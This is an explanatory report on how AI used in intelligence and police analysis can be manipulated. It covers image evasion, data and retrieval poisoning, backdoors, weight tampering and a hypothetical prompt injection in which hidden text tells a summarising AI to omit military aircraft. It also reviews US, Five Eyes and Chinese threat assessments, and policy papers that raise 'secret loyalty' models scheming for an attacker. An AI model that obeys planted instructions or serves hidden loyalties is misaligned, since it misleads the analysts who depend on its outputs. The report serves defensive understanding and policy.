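# Adversarial Manipulation of AI Used in Intelligence Analysis and Investigations

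## How AI is used in intelligence analysis, and the ways it can be manipulated

Adversarial manipulation of an AI system is deliberate interference with its data, model, inputs or hardware to make it produce the outputs an attacker wants. This matters to intelligence agencies and criminal investigators because both now use AI to process the raw material they collect before people assess it. These systems rank and translate incoming files, count objects in photographs, match names and faces, and draft summaries. Someone who can manipulate one of these steps can influence an analyst's conclusion without lying to the analyst directly.

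Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, is older than today's chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, traces the field's early work to 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Researchers corrupted a system's training data for the first time in 2006, fooled image-recognising neural networks in 2013 and planted hidden triggers in them in 2017.

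### One report, from collection to finished assessment

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency wants to know whether a rival air force is moving bombers to a forward airfield. It collects several thousand satellite images, some intercepted messages, local press reports and posts by people who live near the base. Analysts don't have time to go through it all, so a model scores each item for likely relevance and they start at the top of the list. Machine translation turns the posts and intercepts into English. An image-recognition model locates the aircraft on the apron, labels them by type and counts them. Matching software links four sources' different spellings of a pilot's name to one person, and compares a face in a squadron photograph with a file of known officers. A language model then searches older reports and the recent press, summarises what it finds, and drafts a paragraph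 on the increase from four bombers to twelve in a week. The analyst checks the draft, adds her judgement and sends it to reviewers. A detective with forty seized phones and a month of camera footage goes through much the same sequence.

Each step passes on less information than it received. An analyst can question a translation that reads oddly, but she never opens the image that triage ranked four-thousandth, so she cannot question it. Nothing in the finished draft shows that the image existed.

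US agencies hold finished analysis to written standards, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues as Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out seven levels of probability, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) through "likely" (55 to 80) and "very likely" (80 to 95) to "almost certain" (95 to 99). It separates likelihood from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. The analyst might therefore write that the bombers will very likely stay through the month, then say in a separate sentence that she has moderate confidence because the count is based on two images. The directive also tells analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, including possible denial and deception, meaning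 an adversary's efforts to hide the truth from collectors and show them something false. ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote for each source on which a judgement depends, with a short description of that source's credibility. It also strongly encourages a summary of the source base.

It is less clear whether a model's output counts as a source. ICD 206 lists people, documents, data records, databases and tweets as examples. It does not list an aircraft detector's count, though its definition seems broad enough to include one. Later rules partly resolve this. Federal News Network reported that a December 2024 standard covers how to cite open-source and commercial data, including services that run on AI. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, requires agencies to design AI, where relevant, so that staff, who remain responsible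 for the analysis, can still meet ICDs 203 and 206. Agencies must also track each model's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has changed it. They must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational or security reasons prevent it.

### How many people use it

The most current public figures on AI use concern the Pentagon. In December 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration has rebranded the War Department, opened GenAI.mil, a secure platform that offers commercial language models to its workforce. It passed one million unique users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*) and had almost 1.7 million by early July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The platform also supported more than 100,000 custom agents, which are assistants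 that carry out tasks with some independence (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). On 1 September the department was opening ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Later that month, a senior official said the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

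The earlier figures appear to be running totals, whereas September's covers a single week, so the rise from 1.7 to 2 million probably understates the growth in use. Sources also disagree about the starting point. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, reports that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, compared 1.5 million AI users in May with roughly 80,000 a year before. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, gives 80,000 as the number of users at the December launch and 1.5 million as the number of daily users. Smith's version is more likely, because Constantin's would mean that nearly everyone who had ever tried the platform was using it every day.

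The counts cover the whole department and don't measure intelligence analysis directly. In Michael's account, intelligence is one of three layers of the department's AI strategy, alongside office work and warfighting. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes a platform that can reportedly analyse files and drone footage and conduct research, though the users it cites mostly praise the platform for memos, slides and award packages. According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), officials have also used it to write reports to Congress. BGR reports that the platform's Gemini model operates at a level for sensitive but unclassified data, and Edwards reports plans to take the platform to higher classification levels. The figures do show that giving documents to a language model is now ordinary across the department, which houses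 several of the largest US intelligence agencies.

### Training, weights and retrieval

An aircraft detector begins as a large set of arbitrary numbers. In training, developers give it photographs in which people have marked the aircraft. A program measures how far each output is from the human label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. The final numbers, called the model's weights, determine its output for any new image. Developers never write down a rule for what a bomber looks like, so nobody can open the model's file and check whether the rule is right.

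Language models are trained in much the same way, except that the basic task is to predict the next fragment of a text. Few organisations train one from scratch. Most fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, which means training it a little further on their own material, so they inherit whatever the first developer's data contained.

Retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages in a document store that seem most relevant and adds them to the model's input with the question. The answer therefore depends on both what the model learned in training months earlier and what the search returns that day, and an adversary may target either.

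Vassilev and colleagues distinguish predictive systems, which assign labels or numbers, from generative ones, which produce text or images. The airfield system uses a predictive detector to count and a generative language model to write the summary. They also classify attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack stops a system from working, and a privacy attack extracts secrets from it. The type most relevant to analysis is the integrity violation, in which the attacker makes a system "produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective" while it appears to run normally.

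### Six ways to get the count wrong

Suppose the state that owns the airfield wants twelve bombers to go unreported.

A rival air force could start with evasion, which means altering an input so that a model that is working properly misreads it. This needs no access to the agency's computers. The air force only has to control what appears in the image, which it can do at its own airfield. It might paint a pattern on the wings or lay patterned sheets over the fuselages so that the detector misses the aircraft. The hard part is finding a pattern that works. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attack) can use optimisation to search for the smallest change to the image that changes the label. An attacker without that knowledge (a "black-box" attack) can submit test images to the model and observe the outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically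 succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An agency's classified detector presumably does not accept queries from a rival air force, so the attacker would have to train a substitute model, find a pattern that fools it, and hope that the pattern also fools the detector. This is called transfer, and it often works, apparently because different models learn overlapping boundaries between classes. A physical pattern must also work despite changes of angle, distance and light. Researchers have achieved this with stickers on road signs and with printed spectacle frames that defeat face recognition.

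The analyst sees a count of zero. If she opens the image, she will probably see twelve bombers, because the pattern targets the model and leaves the aircraft clearly visible to people. Cruder methods can also work. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking firm ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification, some using masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

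Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants or alters training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. This requires control over only some of the data, which can be easy to get. Vassilev and colleagues note that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. The airfield's owner might upload photographs of its new bomber, labeled "transport aircraft", to an open collection of aerial images. If it cannot set the labels, it can use "clean-label" methods, which alter only the images. Crude poisoning that degrades the whole model tends to show up in ordinary accuracy tests. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for only a few chosen cases, so the detector passes its tests and then lists the twelve bombers as transports every time, without any sign of a fault to alert the analyst. The owner could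 poison the language model's training data in a similar way, by publishing web pages that describe the base as a cargo hub.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. Attackers usually create one by poisoning the training data. They add a small mark to some training images and change the labels on those images, so the model learns to associate the mark with the false label. They then need to get the mark into the images the model processes once it is in use. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, though an attacker who can change the training code, for instance at a contractor, can also create a backdoor that way. At the airfield, the trigger could be a white cross on the taxiway. The detector would count aircraft correctly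 for months and earn the analysts' trust, then find none on the apron once the ground crew painted the cross.

The best-known example comes from *TrojAI*, which describes a detection programme at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' research arm. In the example, a classifier sorts people in images into possible soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An adversary who has planted a backdoor, which IARPA calls a trojan, could make the classifier treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. A good trigger is rare in normal operation, so the backdoor stays hidden, but the adversary can produce it when needed. A patch meets both conditions because an army decides what its troops wear and when. It also wouldn't look out of place to a person examining the photograph. IARPA adds that a trojan may persist after someone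 adapts a published model to a new use, so an agency could inherit one from a model published by someone else. Police face matching could be vulnerable in the same way, since researchers have poisoned face-recognition systems with sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

The language model that writes the summary can also be attacked, through prompt injection. It receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable way to separate them, so an attacker can place text in the material that the model then follows as an instruction. The attacker only needs to get a document into that material, by publishing a web page, sending an email or leaving a file on a phone that police will later seize. A local news story about the airfield might include a line in white type on a white background that tells any AI system summarising the page to leave out military aircraft.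 The detector still counts twelve aircraft, but the analyst reads a fluent paragraph about runway repairs. She will catch the omission only if she compares the summary with the count or looks at the story's underlying text. Vassilev and colleagues list this indirect form of prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy attacks, since a planted instruction can also make a system stall or leak information.

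Retrieval poisoning means planting documents where a system will look them up when it answers a question. The documents contain false claims rather than commands, and are worded so that the search ranks them highly. Access again means the ability to write to any source that the search covers, which anyone can do on the open web. The airfield's owner might seed a dozen articles about an air show, and the summary would then explain the twelve bombers as visiting aircraft on display. The analyst would find this summary unusually persuasive because it cites real pages that do support it. Her endnotes could fully comply with ICD 206. Unlike data poisoning, retrieval poisoning leaves the model's weights unchanged, so deleting the documents fixes the problem. A system already in use has this kind of exposure. BGR reports that Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against cached Google search results,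 and that some service members worry that this could corrupt the integrity of its data.

The last route is to tamper with the weights or the hardware directly. This requires the deepest access, through an insider, a supplier or a break-in where the agency stores its models. Someone who can edit the weights can insert a backdoor without touching the training data, so an audit of that data would not reveal it. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and associate it particularly with supply chains and with federated learning, in which many parties train one model jointly and any of them can send in a corrupt update. They also describe backdoors in the structure of the network itself. A doctored chip could return wrong arithmetic under chosen conditions while the model file stays intact. The NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform beneath a model to conventional cybersecurity.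 As with any backdoor, the analyst at the airfield desk would see correct counts until the attacker's chosen conditions occurred.

### What falls outside the subject

A detector may also miss twelve bombers because it snowed and its training set held few winter scenes. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such accidental errors from their taxonomy because no adversary is involved. But snow and a painted pattern produce the same wrong count, so an analyst cannot tell from the output alone which one caused it. An adversary can also exploit a natural trojan, a weakness that works like a backdoor but that the model learned by chance from ordinary data, without having planted anything.

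Fakes that deceive only people are also outside the scope of this report. An example is a forged video of an empty runway that an analyst watches and believes, whatever software made the video. If the same video also enters a document store and distorts an AI-generated summary, that effect is within scope. An adversary's own use of AI to write propaganda or study satellite images of its rivals is out of scope, because the agency's systems still work as intended.

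Stealing a model breaches its secrecy but doesn't change its outputs. Theft can, however, be the first stage of an attack on those outputs. An air force with a stolen copy of the detector can test its paint on that copy instead of on a substitute built by guesswork.

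## What official threat assessments have said

Most public warnings from intelligence agencies about hostile states and AI concern how those states use it, for example to write propaganda or break into networks. Some concern states stealing or copying it. Both kinds of warning are now common. Official warnings about adversarial manipulation, in which a hostile state corrupts AI that somebody else relies on, are rare. China issued the most detailed recent one.

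### The American assessment of March 2026

Each year, ODNI sends Congress the US intelligence agencies' collective view of the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the coming year. Its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is 34 pages long, and about one page covers AI. Most of that page concerns competition, although the title of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) suggests that the assessment treats AI mainly as a danger. ODNI calls AI a defining technology of the century, describes China as the most capable competitor, and judges that China aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. It also explains why advanced chips matter and notes that militaries have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. It adds that AI could help to design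 weapons, shape cyber operations on both sides and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous.

In one sentence on intelligence analysis, ODNI writes that AI lets analysts make sense of immense datasets quickly and generate new ideas about complex security issues. In the next, it warns that these applications, along with the military ones, carry risks that need careful human engineering before broad deployment. The only risk it names is "AI autonomy", meaning a machine acting on its own. It doesn't mention data poisoning, backdoors, prompt injection, theft of models, or any attack on the intelligence agencies' own AI.

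Neither the cyber section nor the passage on quantum computing covers the subject. The cyber section deals with espionage, ransomware and hidden access to infrastructure, and never mentions AI. In the quantum passage, ODNI warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break current encryption and compromise the confidentiality and integrity (freedom from alteration) of financial, health and government data. The passage doesn't apply the same concern to the data that AI systems learn from or retrieve.

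Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) went a little further than the written text on cyber operations. She said AI would likely accelerate cyber threats, and gave the example of an August 2025 extortion operation in which attackers used an AI tool against government, health and emergency bodies, and religious institutions. She also stressed that people must keep control of machines that might autonomously act against American interests.

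Gabbard came closest to discussing manipulation when she said that "AI adoption at scale across the spectrum of usage poses serious risks." She went straight on to weapons design and targeting, which suggests a narrow meaning, although the remark could cover a corrupted model used by an analyst, since intelligence agencies are adopting AI at scale. Her earlier prepared remarks, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), also support the narrow reading. In that version, the sentence opened with the possibility of China overtaking the United States and did not call the risks "serious", so it seems to have started as a point about the race with China. Her House testimony the next day, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), covers AI in nearly the same words. She did not mention attacks on the agencies'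 own models in either hearing.

### Adversaries who use AI

The two previous editions contain more about hostile uses of AI. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, credits the latest edition with the first dedicated section on technological challenges. The heading is more prominent than before, but ODNI's *2024 Intelligence Community Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) already had a section called "Disruptive Technology", where ODNI listed deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons among the possible unintended consequences of progress in AI.

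In the 2024 section, ODNI also reported that Russia was using AI to create deepfakes and was "developing the capability to fool experts". Such experts include imagery analysts and police video examiners. ODNI didn't mention that the same forgeries could mislead a model that transcribes or summarises video. It suggested that people in war zones and unstable political environments were high-value targets.

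In the China chapter of its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), ODNI judged that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, "probably plans" to use large language models to generate "information deception attacks", create fake news, imitate personas and enable attack networks. "Probably" is equivalent to "likely" on ICD 203's scale. This judgement about intent comes closer to describing manipulation of AI than anything else in the chapters on China and Russia. ODNI didn't specify whether the PLA meant to deceive people, machines or both. People are the more natural reading, since fake news and false personas are old tools of propaganda, but fake news could also poison retrieval, as the invented air show did at the airfield.

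The same edition describes cases that had already occurred. In 2024, pro-China accounts used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments in the United States over drugs, immigration and abortion. Russia was using what ODNI called highly capable deepfakes to spread misinformation, and had used AI-enabled equipment against drones in Ukraine. The 2026 edition omits all of these cases. It still lists disinformation among Russia's tools but doesn't connect it with AI. Defense One and Kozlowskyj both noted the omission.

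On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a more urgent warning about the use of AI. According to Regan's CNN report, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, the agencies forecast that frontier models' capabilities would exceed industry expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They added that adversaries were already using AI to move faster and more effectively.

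That warning is about intruders who use AI to break into networks. Such an intruder might then alter an intelligence agency's models if the network held them, but in Regan's account the agencies don't mention this possibility. They advise organisations to patch old software, limit access to critical systems, and add AI tools to their security work to find weaknesses and spot unusual behaviour sooner. This is reasonable advice against fast intruders, but adding AI tools also gives defenders more AI that someone could manipulate, and the CNN report mentions no warning about that.

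### Adversaries who copy it

In the 2025 assessment, ODNI reported that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies in Asia, Europe and North America. It added that Chinese entities were involved in as much as 80 per cent of US economic espionage cases as of 2021. Both figures directly follow a paragraph on China's AI strategy but cover technology in general. ODNI didn't state how much of the stolen material concerned AI.

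In a joint advisory of September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, a standard technique in which developers train one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had sent millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The companies routed requests through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide a user's country of origin, and spread them over pools of paid accounts to stay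 under usage limits.

The agencies stated the copying as fact and used a probability term only for the claim that the Chinese government "likely" knew about it. Distillation uses a model's ordinary interface and leaves the original unchanged, and nothing in the reported findings suggests that any of the six firms altered an American model. The connection with manipulation is indirect, in that an attacker could use a good imitation as a substitute model. But the agencies' concern, as Help Net Security reports it, is that copying narrows the American lead.

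As countermeasures, the three agencies suggest that providers send suspected copiers to weaker models without telling them, or vary the style and reasoning of correct answers so that they make poorer training material. They say a provider that has confirmed malicious distillation may alter the responses without telling the operator, though it should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when it changes a model. This is close to data poisoning by American companies against Chinese developers. The agencies evidently understand that anyone who trains a model on material from an untrusted source can be fed bad material. The same is true of an American agency that fine-tunes a model on text from the open web.

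### Adversaries who corrupt it

The clearest American warning came in March 2021, in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. The commission described AI systems as a new target for attack and listed evasion, data poisoning and model copying among the methods that companies and researchers had already documented. It presented these as attacks that had already happened, though against commercial systems. It also criticized developers for mostly treating the protection of AI as an afterthought.

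The contrast with the 2026 assessment is large, but the comparison is partly unfair. The commission had a mandate to study AI alone and filled more than 700 pages, while ODNI has to cover cartels, missiles, terrorism and a dozen regional conflicts in 34 pages. It would be fairer to expect one sentence on the subject in the cyber section, but that section doesn't include one.

China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, published a warning about "AI poisoning" on WeChat on 21 April 2026. According to *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, the ministry defined data poisoning as slipping malicious data, disguised as normal samples, into a large model's training data to weaken the model or make it less accurate. The ministry wrote that companies often use the method in cut-throat competition and that it might even involve espionage.

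One of the three types of poisoning the ministry listed is contamination at the source. Criminals use tools for "generative engine optimisation", which means writing web content so that chatbots will repeat it, to mass-produce invented product descriptions, fake reviews and malicious comparisons. Models take in this material during training and when they retrieve information to answer a question, and a small amount of it can become what the ministry called the "standard answer". The description combines data poisoning with retrieval poisoning, which need different remedies.

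Another type is the hidden backdoor. The ministry said criminals use fine-tuning, plug-ins or tampered interfaces to embed triggered instructions in a model's weights. When a particular keyword or product category appears, the model gives a false answer prepared in advance. Routine checks rarely find the backdoor, and the ministry regarded it as a direct threat to AI in government, medicine and finance. The account is imprecise on one point, since plug-ins and tampered interfaces alter what surrounds the model, not its weights. Otherwise it closely matches the backdoors in the NIST taxonomy.

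The remaining "type" describes the market. UDN reports that the ministry saw a complete underground industry, with separate trades for developing the tools, generating content, registering accounts, posting in bulk and manipulating rankings. Parts of it cross borders, and the ministry argued that foreign forces could easily exploit them.

The ministry then set out three groups of harm. Under national data security, it warned that poisoning public, industry and training data would distort the statistics, decision-making data and regulatory data that the government and companies base their choices on. This closely resembles the danger to intelligence analysis, where a state misjudges its situation because someone has corrupted the systems that inform it. The 2026 American assessment contains nothing comparable. Under social security and public welfare, the ministry described false recommendations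 that lead people to buy substandard food, medicine or financial products.

The ministry put political harm first. It warned that hostile forces abroad might use the same optimisation tools to spread rumours, smear the Communist Party and carry out "ideological infiltration". This shifts the warning from how a model is attacked to whether its answers are acceptable to the Party. A forged crop statistic and an accurate foreign article about corruption could both enter a model's training data from abroad and displease the ministry, but only the forgery would make the model less accurate. A government that censors its press has an obvious reason not to distinguish between the two. That would make any count of poisoning incidents the ministry published hard to interpret, though it doesn't discredit the technical account, which agrees with independent research.

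The post is also limited as evidence. UDN's report on it names no victim, model or incident. The examples of contamination are almost all commercial, which suggests that the ministry was extrapolating from fake reviews to espionage. The ministry sensibly advises developers to verify where their training text comes from and keep records that let them trace it. ICD 505 requires something similar of US agencies.

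The documents also differ in whether they claim a capability, an intention or an observed event, and in how much confidence they state.

| Document | Subject | What it claims | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Corruption | Events: attacks on commercial systems | Presented as fact |
| ODNI, 2024 (technology section) | Use | Event: Russian deepfakes. Capability in development: fooling experts | Presented as fact |
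| ODNI, 2025 (China and Russia chapters) | Use, theft | Events: AI news anchors, deepfakes, stolen intellectual property. Intent: deception by the PLA with language models | "Probably" for the PLA's plans; events presented as fact |
| ODNI, 2026 | Use | Event: AI in targeting. Intent: Chinese leadership by 2030 | No probability given |
| Gabbard, March 2026 | Use | Event: the 2025 extortion operation. Forecast: faster cyber threats | "Likely" for the forecast |
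| Chinese ministry, April 2026 (UDN) | Corruption | Event: an underground market. Capability: backdoors. Possible intent: foreign infiltration | "May" for foreign involvement |
| Five Eyes, June 2026 (Regan) | Use | Forecast: much stronger cyber capability within months | "Anticipated", with no probability |
| CISA, NSA and FBI, September 2026 (Help Net Security) | Copying | Event: distillation since at least late 2024 | Copying presented as fact; government knowledge "likely" |

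Neither warning about corruption uses a probability scale, so readers can't tell whether an attack on a government's AI was judged a remote possibility or about as likely as not. The American agencies were much more specific about distillation, naming companies, models and dates.

### Why the public record might be so thin

Secrecy is the most obvious explanation. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defends the latest edition on these grounds, arguing that it drew on large volumes of classified information and probably couldn't include more detail in public. ODNI offers policymakers further information in a classified setting. Agencies also have good reasons to keep a particular case secret. If an agency announced that it had found a backdoor in an imagery model, the adversary would learn that the operation had failed, and perhaps which model the agency uses.

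But agencies can discuss the subject publicly without revealing specific cases. NIST publishes a taxonomy of the attacks, IARPA describes its backdoor research on a public website, and the NSA has issued open guidance on securing AI systems. ODNI could have included one general sentence about poisoned data without revealing anything the US government hadn't already published. The distillation advisory also shows that agencies will release quite detailed findings when they want companies to act on them.

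There may be no cases to report, but their absence from the document doesn't show that, because ODNI also leaves out things it knows about. The 2025 edition named Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to gain hidden access to American infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, a compromise of American telecommunications. The 2026 edition names neither, as Kozlowskyj points out, though it still describes China's ability to compromise infrastructure in general terms. It also omits AI-generated disinformation, which ODNI had given examples of a year earlier.

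The assessment also covers threats that have no known cases. In 2026 ODNI spent several paragraphs on a quantum computer that could break encryption, while acknowledging that no country has built one. So even if nobody has ever corrupted an intelligence agency's model, that alone can't explain why the assessment leaves out this threat. ODNI must also have judged it less important or less suitable for the document, or not considered it at all.

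The remaining explanation is low priority, which fits the text fairly well. ODNI limits the assessment to the most direct and serious threats of the coming year and cautions in the foreword against treating every problem as equally important. But the agencies may give the problem higher priority internally than the public document suggests. The National Interest (2026) rates the cyber analysis highly overall but criticizes the 2026 edition for hedging on specific cyber operations now under way, which are not a minor concern. ODNI's ICD 505 also requires agencies to track provenance, so at least some officials there take tampering seriously. The assessment's focus on what foreign actors do may also play a part, since officials may regard weaknesses in the agencies' own analytic tools as a subject for security manuals and closed hearings.

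The public evidence therefore rules out the explanation that the subject itself is secret. It doesn't show whether the intelligence community has found manipulated models and not disclosed them, has looked and found none, or has barely looked. A declassified incident would help settle the question, as would a direct answer from a Director of National Intelligence to a senator who asked whether the agencies test their models for tampering and what they have found.

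## Two views of how serious the danger is

Because official assessments contain little about manipulation, think tanks, former officials and journalists have conducted most of the public debate about it. Some of them regard corrupted AI as a strategic vulnerability that a hostile state could prepare in peacetime and use in a crisis. Others point to the trouble that ordinary errors and careless use already cause, and doubt that defending against exotic attacks is worth the money.

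### Corrupted AI as a strategic vulnerability

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, an April memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) begins with agencies' reliance on data and models they don't control. Defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public language models for classified work, so they inherit whatever strangers have put into Wikipedia, web pages and open datasets. Someone who corrupts one of these sources can reach every organisation that builds on it without breaking into any of them, which Hershkovitz calls a "one-to-many" risk.

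He next argues that the target never sees the original manipulation. A propagandist needs somebody to read the fake article, and the reader may become suspicious. Poisoned data affects a tool before the analyst uses it, so she sees only a summary or a ranking from software she uses every day. Looking the answer up elsewhere may not help, because analysts consult many of the same public sources that models learn from. If a Wikipedia article is false, the model's summary and the analyst's own background reading may well contain the same error.

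The effect can also lie dormant until a crisis. Hershkovitz describes a backdoor whose trigger appears only in certain conditions, such as a pattern on an adversary's vehicles, radio interference typical of combat, or a phrase that officers type into a command system during a particular mission. Peacetime tests never include the trigger, so the model passes them, and the government can't deter an attack it doesn't know about. When the model does fail, the failure looks like ordinary drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs as the world changes, so the attacker can deny involvement.

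Hershkovitz describes the AI system as a three-storey building to show how damage spreads. The ground floor is the data layer, where people collect, label and check information. Above it is the algorithm layer, where training turns data into a model's weights. The top floor is the application layer, where people use the outputs to make decisions. In the airfield example, the rival air force's mislabelled photographs enter on the ground floor. On the middle floor, training on them makes the detector classify the new bomber as a transport aircraft, and on the top floor the analyst reports no bombers. She could inspect everything on her own floor and find nothing wrong. An attacker can also start higher up, such as by publishing a model that already contains a backdoor. Hershkovitz concentrates on the data layer because he thinks national security officials tend to treat data as an engineering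 detail.

A wrong assessment at a decisive moment is the obvious harm. Hershkovitz is just as worried about trust. Commanders who merely suspect poisoning may slow their decisions, overrule their systems or abandon them, and the adversary gains the initiative even if the model was clean. He therefore advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur and to practise working with systems they can't fully trust. (Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the Defence Ministry's research directorate supported the project, so the bodies that would pay for such defences also helped to pay for the case in favour of them.)

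A former official who led digital transformation at the CIA makes a similar case in an essay for The Cipher Brief, a national security website, apparently from spring 2025. The former official calls protecting AI from manipulation "counter-AI". Agencies used to worry about adversaries stealing their data, and now they must also worry about adversaries changing how machines interpret it. An attack on the systems that support intelligence analysis might make them miss an important pattern or produce a misleading conclusion, and few people would be in a position to notice.

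The essay is most useful on why agencies might be unprepared. Defenders have to cover every weakness because an attacker needs only one. Few people understand both machine learning and security, organisations often put the two in separate teams, and many senior leaders think about AI as they would any other system. The author claims to have seen first-hand how hostile operations against AI were changing the threat, but describes no incident. Secrecy rules might well explain the omission, but readers still have no case against which to check the author's professional judgement.

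*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, which performance tests should reveal fairly quickly. Subversion makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a political slant, for example towards the Chinese Communist Party, which evaluators can find by asking it enough sensitive questions. A backdoor is harder to find. The worst possibility is a "secret loyalty", where the model schemes for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger. An analyst's assistant with a secret loyalty could understate an adversary's strength in whatever way suited each question, so testers would have no single phrase or image to look for.

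Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They think insiders and terrorist groups are moderately likely to try, and they expect little from criminals, who can make money more easily from ransomware. An outsider can poison the public text used in a model's early training without access to the company that builds it. The data for later training is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider to poison it, but the insider can examine the company's filters and write material that gets past them.

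One of their four recommendations is a programme of red-team exercises, in which friendly experts play the attacker. Their model is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA), using only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment, simulated attacks on US military networks and critical infrastructure and found the defences inadequate. The findings led the US to create an organisation that eventually became US Cyber Command.

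Few people can both break into a well-defended network and poison a model, so Banerjee and Aarne would split the work. Teams from the intelligence community would try to reach an AI company's training data and computers. Specialist security firms would start with some access and try to corrupt a model, using isolated test equipment to avoid ruining a training run worth millions. These firms would have every advantage in the first round, including full knowledge of the defences, and fewer advantages in each later round. This should show how much protection a developer needs before its staff can detect and block the attack. One or two companies would volunteer for the pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the government could require developers with large federal contracts to participate.

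Banerjee and Aarne admit that they don't know how to rehearse the poisoning of early training data, because later training may remove whatever the attacker planted. This is an important gap in their plan because it is the attack an outsider can attempt without any access.

### Error and haste as the nearer danger

A chatbot can hallucinate, giving a false answer that reads like a true one, even when no one has attacked it. The case for putting such errors ahead of attacks starts with how often they could happen. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one answer in a thousand contained a serious mistake (a rate invented for illustration), that would mean tens of thousands of mistakes. Most would end up in memos and slides, but a few could reach an intelligence report.

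Haste makes these mistakes less likely to be caught. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to remove barriers to AI and make it available to military and civilian staff at every level of classification. According to Ynetnews, officials told CNN that different parts of the military and intelligence community use different tools under inconsistent instructions. No single set of rules covers how to verify AI-generated information before someone acts on it. Several veteran intelligence officials said the technology increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly.

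The people who warn about attacks also concede points that weaken the case for urgency. Hershkovitz writes in his summary that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical, but in his technical chapter he writes that attacks on the training of language models now in use "remain largely theoretical". None of his four main cases took place inside an intelligence agency. Two are demonstrations by researchers. The other two are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016, and the Russian-linked Pravda network, which places propaganda where models may pick it up.

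Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning public training data as "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the planted text survives filtering, enters the training set or has the intended effect. They also judge that the models available when they wrote lacked the intelligence and independence for secret loyalties, but they expect this to change in the near future.

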